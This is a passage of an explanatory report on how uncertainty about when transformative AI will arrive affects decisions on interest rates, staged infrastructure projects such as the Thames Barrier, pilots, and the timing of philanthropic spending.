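where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and *σ* measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. A yearly risk of extinction adds to *ρ*. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. At 31%, $100 due in twenty years is worth 45 cents today, compared with $55 at 3%.

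A rate that high would not rule out every long-lived project. If a benefit *b* grows as fast as the economy forever, its value today is about *b* / (*r* − *g*). With the figures above, that is 100 times *b* whether growth is 1% or 30%, because the interest rate rises by as much as the growth rate. The water plant would lose value because its savings are fixed at $5 million a year, but a power line whose benefits grow with the economy might not.

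Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which growth would leave interest rates unchanged or lower them. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', they won't save less when everyone gets richer. New goods could also keep extra money as desirable as it was before the growth. Uncertainty about growth lowers rates because it makes people save as a precaution. With *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in yearly growth would lower the rate by 2 points.

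Chow and colleagues tested the theory that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and also used inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates. In an earlier forum post, they had argued that because thirty- to fifty-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

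Real rates have since risen. The US government's ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.78% on 23 November 2026, about a percentage point more than a year earlier, and the thirty-year bonds yielded 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that an auction of the ten-year bonds four days earlier cleared at 2.903%, the highest since July 2002. These rates are far below 31%, and analysts disagree about how much AI has affected them.

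Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that many investors blame heavy borrowing for the rise in yields. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, while the US government was heading for a deficit of $1.9 trillion. Unlike the mechanism in the Ramsey rule, competition for savings would raise rates even if nobody expected faster growth.

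Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes the rise to government debt. In early November AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. One week is weak evidence, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied market reactions to news more systematically. They note that many estimates of the normal US real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and find that neither AI news nor news about public finances explains the increase.

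The most direct test suggests the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around the dates of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly with releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

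In a simple model, this means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Thirty lasting revisions of that size would have taken about 1.5 points off expected growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and discuss other explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that investors were expecting less growth. Good news about AI might, for example, improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

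In another explanation, most of the gains go to people who own shares, and everyone else wants safe savings. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models this, with growth rising from 2% to 11%, the risk-free rate falling to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rising from 6% to over 20%. In that case, a government could borrow very cheaply to build a reservoir, but a private company selling shares to build a toll road would need a higher expected return than it does now.

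A planner doesn't need to settle this argument to choose a discount rate, because she can look up her borrowing cost. But a higher rate makes waiting cheaper. At 3%, the town with the expiring water licence should wait if the chance that AI makes the reservoir unnecessary is above 77%. At 5%, that threshold falls to 53%.

### When everyone waits

A delay that makes sense for one company can do damage if thousands delay at once. In Nicholas Bloom's 2009 model, companies can't easily reverse investment or hiring, so they pause both when uncertainty jumps. Output across the economy falls by about 1% within roughly six months, then recovers and overshoots as companies catch up. Productivity growth also slows during the pause, because productive companies stop expanding and unproductive ones stop shrinking.

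Other studies also find that uncertainty lowers investment, but suggest that the effect isn't huge. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found it in a panel of American manufacturing firms. Pindyck and Solimano's *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* compared developing and industrialised countries and found a moderate effect, larger in the developing ones. Neither finding contradicts Bar-Ilan and Strange, since few factories take as long to build as a reservoir.

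Bloom's companies recover quickly because the uncertainty passes within months. Uncertainty about AI could last for decades, so a planner who waits for it to pass may miss her last safe start date.

Lead times can lengthen for everyone when many buyers postpone orders at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that utilities normally order 100 large transformers a year and factories can make 110. If the utilities halve their orders for three years and then place all the postponed ones together, the factories face a backlog of 150. Normal orders leave capacity to clear only ten of these a year, so the backlog lasts fifteen years, and the last utilities in the queue wait more than a year longer than usual. The wait would be even longer if the factories had laid off workers during the lull.

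There is little direct evidence so far that uncertainty about AI is delaying roads, power lines or water projects. In 2026 AI seems to have affected other builders mainly through its own construction boom. A strategist at the BlackRock Investment Institute told Robertson that competition for capital was "relatively unprecedented in recent times". Data centres also need transformers and cables, so they join the same queues as other projects. Haver Analytics points out that a higher real interest rate raises the return any company's investment must earn, including the AI build-out.

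If the boom ended suddenly, manufacturers would have spare capacity and contractors would be looking for work. A ministry that already had its permits could then order at once, probably at lower prices, while one that had put off applying for them would still be years from being able to order.

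## Staged, modular and reversible project designs

A ministry that gets its permits before construction becomes cheap spends a little money to keep the option of building a large project. Designers can create similar options in most projects. Most of the calculations so far were for a single payment, made now or later, but the owner can often change how much she has to commit at each date.

### Ways to commit less at once

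Staging means splitting a project into parts and deciding on each part when its turn comes. A college might open with one building and decide five years later whether to add a second. This helps an owner who expects to learn something between the stages, such as whether AI has begun to do the jobs the college trains people for. The first stage should be useful even if nobody builds the second. In 2023 the British government cancelled the northern half of High Speed 2 while the southern half was under construction. Trains to Manchester will finish the journey on the existing line, and the National Audit Office warned in 2024 that they might have fewer seats than the trains already running.

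Modular designs use many small, identical units that each work alone, such as solar panels or prefabricated classrooms. They suit an owner who doesn't know how much capacity she will need, because she can stop after any unit.

Buying the land or getting the permits first keeps a site available and shortens the wait for the finished project. This helps an owner who is unsure when, or whether, she will need the project. She can usually sell the land, but not the permits, which also expire. Planning permission in England normally lapses if nobody starts building within three years.

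A lease lets an organization use an asset and return it when the contract ends, which helps if it can't tell how long it will need the asset. The leasing company takes on the risk that the asset will no longer be needed and charges for it, so leases are cheap only for assets that other customers would also want.

A company that builds a standard warehouse can sell it if its own plans change, but resale gives little protection against a change that affects every buyer at once. If AI reduces one firm's need for office space, it will probably reduce its neighbours' need too, and the firm will have to sell its building when prices are low.

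### A car park with stronger columns

*Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) uses a widely taught example, loosely based on a car park at the Bluewater shopping centre in England, to estimate the value of building a car park that can be expanded. Drivers are expected to fill 750 spaces when it opens and another 750 within ten years. Each occupied space brings in $10,000 a year, each space built costs $2,000 a year to run, and the land costs $3.6 million a year to lease. Each level holds 200 cars. Construction costs start at $16,000 a space and increase for higher levels. The discount rate is 12%.

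If demand followed the forecast exactly, the best size for the car park would be six levels, with a net present value of $6.24 million. But demand could turn out up to 50% higher or lower, and across 2,000 simulated futures the six-level car park was worth only $2.87 million on average. The owner pays to run empty floors when demand is weak but gains little when it is strong because the car park is already full. Five levels did slightly better, averaging $2.94 million.

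The flexible design starts with four levels, on footings and columns strong enough to carry more, which adds 5%, or about $0.7 million, to the initial cost. The owner then adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. This design is worth $5.12 million on average, and the owner spends $14.5 million at the start instead of $22.7 million. In the worst simulated outcomes she loses $12.6 million instead of $24.7 million. She also does a little better in the best ones, because she can keep adding levels, and in one simulation the car park ends up with nine.

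de Neufville and colleagues put the value of the flexibility at $2.25 million, which is its advantage over the six-level design. Five levels is the better fixed design, so $2.18 million is a fairer figure. Even that is probably a little high. In their spreadsheet a fifth level costs the same whether builders include it at the start or add it years later, and the owner loses no income while they work overhead. The high discount rate also favors the flexible design, because it makes every postponed dollar much cheaper.

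### The same design when AI is the uncertainty

The project in the earlier example cost 100 and yielded 8 a year until transformative AI arrived, in either 5 or 40 years with equal odds. Suppose the planner can split it into a first stage that costs 30 and yields 2.4 a year, and a second that costs 70 and yields 5.6. She builds the first stage now. In three years she will know when AI will arrive, and she will build the second stage only if the wait is the longer one.

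If AI comes early, the first stage yields 2.4 a year for five years, which is worth 11.0 today, so she loses 19.0. If AI comes late, she gains 25.5 from the first stage and 49.5 from the second.

| Plan | AI in 5 years | AI in 40 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | −63.4 | 84.9 | 10.8 |
| Build the first stage now, and the second in three years if AI is late | −19.0 | 75.0 | 28.0 |
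| Buy land for 30 now, then build or sell the land in three years | −2.5 | 68.2 | 32.8 |
| Wait three years, then build everything if AI is late | 0 | 70.8 | 35.4 |

Staging is much better than building everything at once, but waiting is better still. The staged plan builds 30% of the project now and delays the other 70%, so its value is 30% of the value of building everything now (10.8) plus 70% of the value of waiting (35.4). Splitting a project into stages of equal quality therefore can't beat the better of those two plans unless the first stage does something that waiting can't.

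Building a first stage might keep the opportunity open by securing a site that could otherwise go to another buyer. In that case, staging is better than waiting once the chance of losing the site within three years is above about 21%. If the planner could only build everything or wait, building would be better once that chance is above about 70%.

The first stage might also yield a larger share of the benefit than of the cost. If the first 30 of spending yielded 4.4 of the 8 a year, building that stage now would be as good as waiting. If it yielded more than about 4.8, the second stage wouldn't be worth building even after good news, and the planner should settle for a small project.

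The land purchase in the table assumes that she can sell the land for what she paid, so holding it costs her only three years' interest. If the land had no resale value, the plan would be worth 19.1. A lease could be better than any of these plans. If she could rent the whole project for 7 a year, she would make 1 a year while she waited, a total of 2.8 in today's money, on top of the 35.4. But a leasing company with no other customer for the equipment would lose money at that rent.

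Building everything now beats waiting if it can be sold when AI arrives for more than about 57% of its cost. Few reservoirs or colleges would resell for that much, but a fleet of ordinary buses might if other cities still wanted them.

### The Thames Barrier and adaptive pathways

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Its operators close it when a high tide or a storm threatens to overtop the river walls upstream. As seas rise, they close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, has had a staged plan for the estuary, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012.

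Under the plan, the Environment Agency and riverside landowners raise the walls in steps. According to the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, some walls downstream of the barrier need another 30 to 60 centimetres by 2040, and some upstream need about 50 centimetres by 2050. By 2040 the Agency will also choose among seven options for the barrier itself, from upgrading it to building a new one further downstream, and the chosen option has to be working by 2070. The Agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships by about 2120, and none of the seven options would rule that out.

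These options cost money to keep open. Until the Agency chooses one, it needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. It has marked two areas where a new barrier might go, one of 4 square kilometres and one of 7, and has not yet narrowed them down.

Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues set out a general method in 2013 and tried it on the Rhine delta. Planners first ask under what conditions each measure would stop being good enough. A wall might cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, which gives it a century if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and fifty years if it rises 10. They then draw a diagram, rather like a metro map, of which measures can follow which. Some measures leave room to switch later, while others would force the owner to scrap earlier work. Planners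 pick first steps that leave several good options open, and choose the signs that will show when to switch.

The Thames plan separates what to build from when to build it. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines move earlier but the required wall heights stay the same. A town that is unsure about AI can plan the same way, by tying its second college building to student numbers rather than to a forecast date.

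The Environment Agency checks the Thames estuary every five years and updates its plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It tracks sea levels, the number of homes, the condition of the walls and government policy. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full update changed.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
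|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, so the 2070 date stayed. Other dates changed for different reasons. The barrier was closing more often, and higher walls upstream would let more high tides pass without a closure. The Agency brought forward the choice of a successor to leave time for planning and approval. It also reconsidered some options that it had ranked lower in 2012, because the costs and benefits of all seven now looked much closer together.

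A 15-year monitoring review followed in August 2026. That month the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the Agency thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that a new barrier could cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates, and take up to 30 years to build. The Agency's flood director, Caroline Douglass, confirmed only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026).

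If the officials are right, the 2040 deadline is too late. With a thirty-year lead time, a barrier needed in 2070 already requires a decision by 2040, so the plan had no slack. A barrier needed in 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one needed in 2050 would have required it by 2020. Thirty years may be too pessimistic, since the first barrier took only ten years to build. But Hannah Cloke, a flood scientist, points out in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* that it took 31 years from the 1953 flood to get that barrier, and she would like a decision before 2040.

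The barrier closed four times in the 1980s and 74 times in the 2010s. Ivan Haigh, a coastal scientist quoted in *Before the flood*, thinks the Agency has to keep closures below about 50 a year. He is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the Agency stops closing it for river floods, forecasts tides better and eventually raises the walls. But officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, fifteen years before the upstream walls are due, and some doubt that the Agency can get so many landowners to raise their walls. The five-yearly checks revealed the problem, but a staged plan works only if the next stage can be ready in time.

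### Trials that make the later choice better

A small pilot is another kind of first stage. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the model behind the "waiting paradox" described earlier, also shows when a company should run a pilot first. In the model, a pilot earns nothing but teaches the staff how to use AI.

As before, *k* is the company's ability to use AI. Let *M* be how good AI will be next period (with today's level set at 1) and *I* the cost of installing an AI system. A company that waits sees how good AI has become and installs the system only if *k* × *M* is greater than *I*. A pilot costs *p* and adds *ℓ* to the company's ability. It is better than waiting when

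*p* < *δ* × E[ max((*k* + *ℓ*) × *M* − *I*, 0) − max(*k* × *M* − *I*, 0) ]

where *δ* reduces next period's gains to today's value and E[ ] is the average over the possible values of *M*. The right-hand side is how much more the later choice is worth to a company that has learned from the pilot.

In the paper's illustration, *k* is 0.8, *ℓ* is 0.4 and *I* is 2. Without a pilot, AI has to reach 2.5 before the company should install it. After a pilot, 1.67 is enough. If the company expects AI to reach about 1.8, the purchase would probably not pay without a pilot but could easily pay after one.

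The table gives the value of each choice, on the model's own scale, when the pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected level of AI | Share of the improvement that a system installed now could absorb | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

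The pilot is the best choice when the company expects AI to improve a lot but a system installed today would miss most of the improvement. When AI is likely to improve only a little, the company loses most of what it spends on the pilot, because it will probably never use what it learned. Installing now is the best choice if the system is easy enough to upgrade. It would have to absorb at least 66% of the improvement at an expected level of 1.4, 48% at 1.8 and 73% at 2.4. The required share falls at first because there is more improvement to absorb, then rises because the pilot gains value faster than the installed system.

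If uncertainty about how good AI will be increases but the average expectation stays the same, the pilot and waiting both become more valuable, while the value of installing now doesn't change. Companies may already be waiting for this reason. The paper cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant came out in late 2022, and attributed this to the value of waiting.

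The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates. The model also assumes that upgradable systems cost nothing extra, which makes installing now look better than it should, and that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may gain if companies follow his advice. His most useful point, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that a pilot is worth paying for only if its lessons still apply after a change of AI model or supplier. Staff who learn which records are reliable and how to check the results can use that knowledge when a better AI model comes out, while a polished demonstration of this year's model will be useless.

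Public bodies can stage projects without AI systems. A town that can't choose between a clerical and a nursing college could run one nursing course in rented rooms to find out how many people apply and whether local hospitals hire the graduates.

### What flexibility costs

Building in small stages often costs more in total. By an old engineering rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with roughly the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant half the size costs about two-thirds as much. If that held for the 100-for-8 project, the two stages would cost 48.6 and 80.7 instead of 30 and 70, and the staged plan would be worth only 4.5, less than the 10.8 from building everything at once. The planner should check how costs scale first, because splitting a pipeline or a dam can easily cost more than the information is worth.

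Modular designs can make up for some of this loss, because a factory that makes thousands of identical units gets better at making them. In Flyvbjerg's records of large projects, the average cost overrun was about 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear plants.

Owners may also pay for flexibility they never use. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a single-deck bridge built strong enough to carry a second deck later. If nobody ever needs the second deck, the money spent on extra steel is wasted. The bridge over the Tagus in Lisbon opened in 1966 with enough strength for a railway, and the first trains crossed it in 1999. At a 3% discount rate, each dollar of extra strength had to save more than $2.65 in 1999 to be worth spending, even if the government had been certain that trains would come. At the 12% rate in the car park example, it would have had to save more than $42. Such preparation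 therefore makes most sense when it is cheap, like the car park's columns, or when the owner is likely to use it within a few years.

### Stages that nobody stops

The staged plan was worth 28.0 because the planner cancelled the second stage after bad news. If she would build it whatever she learned, the plan would be worth only 0.9, much less than building everything now, because the second stage would come late and still lose money half the time. Staging is worse than building everything now once the chance that she will ignore bad news is above about 63%.

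Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that a series of decisions is an option only if the owner can really stop. An option on shares has a fixed price and an expiry date, but managers of a new venture can change its goals as they go. If a product fails with its intended customers, they can try other customers, and nobody can prove that the next attempt will fail too. The more freedom managers have to redefine success, the harder it is to end the project, and an owner who values the project as an option will then pay too much for it.

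Law and politics can also make it hard to stop a project. Britain and France agreed to build the Concorde airliner in a 1962 treaty that had no withdrawal clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel two years later, its lawyers advised that France could claim heavy damages, and the work went on. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. A first stage also creates jobs and contracts, and the people who hold them will lobby for the second stage.

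As with the half-built railway, it can be right to carry on once part of the money is spent, so a badly chosen first stage can trap even a sensible planner. Suppose she learns in year three that AI will arrive 15 years after the start, which would leave the finished project 12 years to run. If the first stage yields 2.4 a year by itself, the second would bring in 55.7 for a cost of 70, and she should stop. If the first stage was only foundations that yield nothing alone, spending the remaining 70 would bring in the whole 8 a year, worth 79.6, and she should carry on, although the project as a whole would lose money. A promoter who wants the whole project built therefore has a reason to put the foundations in the first stage and leave everything useful for the second.

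*Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends deciding before a pilot begins which results would lead to full installation and which would end the pilot. Managers can still argue about the results, so it is safer if funding ends by default, continuing requires a new vote, and the voters are not the people who approved the first stage. The town's nursing course already has this protection if the lease on its rooms ends in June 2030, because the council will then have to decide whether to renew it.

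## Dividing a budget between work that must start now and work that can wait

A council planning one college can take the stages one at a time. But a foundation or ministry usually has more good projects than money, so it has to choose what to fund now and how much to keep. A dollar it spends on feeding children this year can't go towards a water plant in 2029. Most of the work on this choice comes from effective altruism, where donors have built and debated small models.

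### Fast and slow programmes

Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* recommended moving some money from "slow" programmes to "fast" ones, based on a model of a single funder. The funder has a sum *M* that earns interest at rate *r*. Each year she spends *F* on fast programmes, which do good only in that year, and *S* on slow ones, which add to a stock of lasting benefits *B*. The stock shrinks by a fraction *λ* each year.

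yearly change in *M* = *rM* − *F* − *S*

yearly change in *B* = *c* × *S*^*α* − *λB*

When *α* is below 1, each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The funder picks *F* and *S* to make the total of this expression over all years as large as possible:

[(*a* × *F*)^*α* + *B*] × P(no AGI by year *t*) × e^(−*kt*)

Here *a* and *c* set how much good a dollar does, and *k* is a discount rate for everything apart from AI that might end the funder's chances to do good. The most important assumption is in the middle factor, which makes everything in the bracket count as zero once AGI arrives, including the benefits of slow programmes she paid for years earlier.

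In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money earns 5% and the discount rate is 3%. The second example changes only the forecast, to a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040, and the funder spends more on fast programmes.

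Cook plots the results as curves, but a simplified version gives rough numbers. Suppose AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving every year. Both of Cook's forecasts come close to this, with *h* at about 3.9% and 8.7% if the count starts in 2022. A slow programme that does one unit of good in its first year is then worth

1 / (*λ* + *k* + *h*)

while the fast programme is worth 5. The long-run ratio implies that slow benefits fade by about 5% a year, so the slow programme is worth 12.5 if AGI never arrives, 8.4 on the first forecast and 6.0 on the second. If spending four times as much on either kind of programme does twice as much good, the funder should put 14% of each year's spending into fast programmes when she ignores AI, 26% on the first forecast and 41% on the second. Fast programmes get more than half only if the yearly chance of AGI is above 12%.

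These shares change a great deal if some of the slow programme's benefits survive AGI. If half of them do, the programme is worth 9.3 on the second forecast, and the fast share drops from 41% to 23%. Moving the median from 2030 to 2040 made a slightly smaller difference. Cook's two examples of slow programmes, education and animal welfare laws, probably differ in how much of their benefit would survive. AI could eliminate the wage gain from schooling, but an animal welfare law might become more valuable if it still binds farms after AI has made them more efficient.

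Cook also allows for a warning. With probability *w*, which is 50% in both examples, the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything she has left on fast programmes. This adds to the total

*w* × *M*^*α* × P(AGI arrives in year *t*)

The extra term adds value to money still in hand, so a possible warning is a reason to hold some back, even though shorter timelines are a reason to spend sooner. That added value is limited because a fund spent in one year does less than a third as much good as the same fund spread evenly over ten, assuming the same diminishing returns as above and ignoring interest. Cook therefore suggests preparing in advance to spend quickly. One reader proposed HIV treatment that wouldn't be cost-effective for a lifetime but might be for a year, or cheap bednets that wear out after twelve months.

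Another reader found the idea close to parody, because a funder convinced that AGI was imminent would surely try to influence it instead of buying pain relief. Apparently the same person made a softer suggestion in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, that donors could split their giving equally between proven health charities and AI safety. The objection is about which cause matters most, so it has little relevance to someone who has already decided to stay in global health and is only choosing between health programmes. Cook's own warning that the model is illustrative and sensitive to its inputs is a stronger reason to doubt the numbers.

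### Spreading a fund over an unknown number of years

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) asks how much to give away each year from his donor-advised fund, an account whose contents can go only to charity. He assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world. If he knew when that would happen, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects, late gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

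Since he doesn't know the date, he divides the fund according to the odds. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, he gives away half the fund over five years, at 20% of that half each year, and the other half over ten years, at 10%. That comes to 15% of the whole fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, the share of the original fund to give in year *T* is

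*D*(*T*) = the sum of *p*(*t*) / *t* over every year *t* from *T* onwards

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives in year *t*. The rule accepts some waste. If AI arrives after five years, a quarter of the fund is still in the account.

Dickens then tried two curves with a median of seven years. One was log-normal, on which AI is as likely to take twice the median as half of it. The other was the Pareto curve described earlier, which rules out the first three years and has a longer tail. The recommended rate of giving starts at about 20% a year with both curves and then falls, faster with the Pareto. His simulation has to stop at some final year, which probably raises the early figures. If the Pareto curve has no final year, the rule sets giving at 15% a year for three years and 3% by the seventh, when nearly three-quarters of the money has been given away.

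He recommends redoing the calculation before every gift. This matters more than the choice of curve, because a schedule that isn't revised becomes too slow. Suppose a donor follows the Pareto schedule and AI hasn't arrived after seven years. Under the old schedule, the donor would give away about 10% of what remains over the next year, but a fresh calculation raises that to about 23% because AI could now arrive at any time.

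Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) also found that shorter timelines call for faster spending. An early draft of its model gave no value to money left over after AGI, as the 2026 rule does, and recommended spending a much larger share of the budget each decade than the final version. A donor who could still use her money after AGI should therefore give more slowly than the 2026 rule recommends.

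The 2026 rule also leaves out investment returns. Dickens usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, and including that would barely change the results. A commenter instead expected 50–100% a year for a donor who could buy into funds that bet on AI. He argued roughly, supposing that AI, robotics and chips make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will grow to nearly all of it, which would multiply an investment about thirtyfold in a decade. That is 41% a year, so even his lower figure requires choosing investments that outperform the industry as a whole. If he were right, the rule would be badly wrong, because at 50% a year a tenth of the fund would grow in four years to about half of the fund's current value.

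Dickens replied that a fund's recent good years don't predict how it will do in the next few. Shares that do unusually well over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards, and funds that beat the market tend to return to average. Someone who expects AI shares to keep rising fast has to explain why other investors haven't already bid up the price. His reply shows that a donor shouldn't plan on a 50% return, but it doesn't show that AI shares are a bad investment.

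### Saving for the intelligence explosion

If money keeps its value after AI arrives, the deadline in both models disappears. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for large donors to save most of their money and spend it during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think that a donor who expects transformative AI should also expect her investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that markets haven't allowed for this. AI that could fully replace human workers would remove the hiring problems that make charities hard to expand. Prices would also shift, and a donor who adapts faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains for a while.

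A draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an article for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) says she thinks it should be 30–50%. Under Dickens's rule with a seven-year median, the donor would give away about half over the same three and a half years. For AI safety, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended spending at least 5% of capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, at a time when funders were spending at most 3%.

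Carol N's main objection is that other donors are also invested in AI. Suppose a donor could provide half of this year's funding by giving $1 billion now. If she waits until her stock has grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will have grown to $1 trillion. Her share of the funding will fall from 50% to 1%.

This argument is decisive only if her impact depends on her share of total funding. If instead four times as much total funding does twice as much good, she should still give now. On a scale where the first billion counts as 1, her gift now adds 0.41 and her later gift adds 0.16. But the later gift catches up if AI stocks grow about 70-fold, which is inside MacAskill's range, or if they grow tenfold and AI makes every dollar buy seven times as much work. So the answer depends on whether charities will find good uses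 for a trillion dollars a year, and nobody has tried to spend that much.

Carol N also argues that new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and funders need time to learn from their grants. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder can double her giving each year without much waste. She would need almost seven years to reach $1 billion a year if she started from $10 million, but just over three if she started from $100 million. An essay read on the EA Forum Podcast (2026) similarly favours donating early, because people who have made money in the AI boom will probably give more soon, and money given now can help set up the organisations that will spend it.

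MacAskill accepts much of this. According to Carol N, he would fund today's opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks that spending now to give more and better later will often look best. He also worries that his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world learning that has to happen in sequence, however much thinking AI can do. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many of today's grants produce learning. Carol N thinks nearly all of them do, though her employer has an interest in the matter, since she half-jokingly suggests giving $100 million to a Manifund programme.

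Her other example is a better test because it has a deadline. She expects about $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and probably much more in 2028, and money that arrives in 2030 can't influence who holds office before then. Long projects raise the same problem. A commenter on the article cited growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which would have to be ready before the dangerous years.

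thezvi's objection, quoted in the same discussion, is harsher. Saved money will be worth far less, he thinks, because people will by then have lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of funds. Carol N traced part of the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives could still differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. A donor with that belief can expect some of her best chances to come late.

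Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion for reducing the risk of an AI takeover. People who can do the work themselves have the most influence if AI research is fully automated within a few years, but funders have more if it takes closer to ten, because money is easier to use well when there is time to expand. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that hasn't changed much. Even the research note that favors patience lists long-term work that has to begin early. A candidate who might hold high office in 2040 has to win a junior post first, and a Chinese AI safety community will take many years to build.

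The remaining reason to save is to wait for better information. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that an AI safety funder who was almost certain of medium timelines, then learned that they were short, would do 40% more good by switching to the best plan for short timelines. The estimated gain from switching in the opposite direction was 20%. Both estimates assume a large change in the funder's timeline, which is less common than a revision of a year or two.

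For a large donor, the case for saving seems strongest for work that AI could do as soon as someone pays for it, such as computer security or mathematics research. The case is weak for elections and new organisations, and Forethought itself thinks it is much weaker for small donors. Spending as little as 5% by 2029 makes sense only if nearly the whole budget is for work that AI could do on demand.

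### Money and people that don't come back

Savings help only if somebody eventually spends them as intended. A donor may marry, lose interest or come to believe that something else matters more. If she has a 5% chance each year of abandoning her plans (an invented figure), she has about a 60% chance of still holding them after ten years, and the risk almost exactly cancels a 5% annual return. Higher returns can offset a larger risk. If her fund will grow tenfold in four years, saving is worse than spending now only if her yearly chance of abandoning her plans is above about 44%.

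A donor-advised fund stops a donor from spending the money on herself, but she can still change her mind about which charities should get it. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stronger commitment, in which a donor irrevocably hands the money to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution. She then can't redirect the money later, even in response to something she has learned. Since the reason to wait was to learn more, she should fix as little as she can. For example, she might bind the foundation to reducing disease in poor countries and leave it free to decide when and how.

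Money promised by someone else is even less safe. American aid programmes that depended on future payments lost them when the government dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, in 2025. If a health ministry saves its own funds because a foreign government has promised to pay for clinics in 2030, its plan depends on both governments keeping that money available.

A funder can save money for later more easily than she can keep a trained team available. Suppose, with invented figures, that she closes a ten-person research team for three years. Restarting it would cost $0.5 million for recruitment and $1.5 million for a first year in which the new staff learn what the old staff knew. If she instead keeps two of the ten, at a total of $0.3 million a year, they can train the new staff, and restarting costs only the $0.5 million. At a 3% discount rate, keeping the two is cheaper if the chance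 that she will want the team again is above about 64%. Below that, closing the whole team is better unless the two would do useful work in the meantime.

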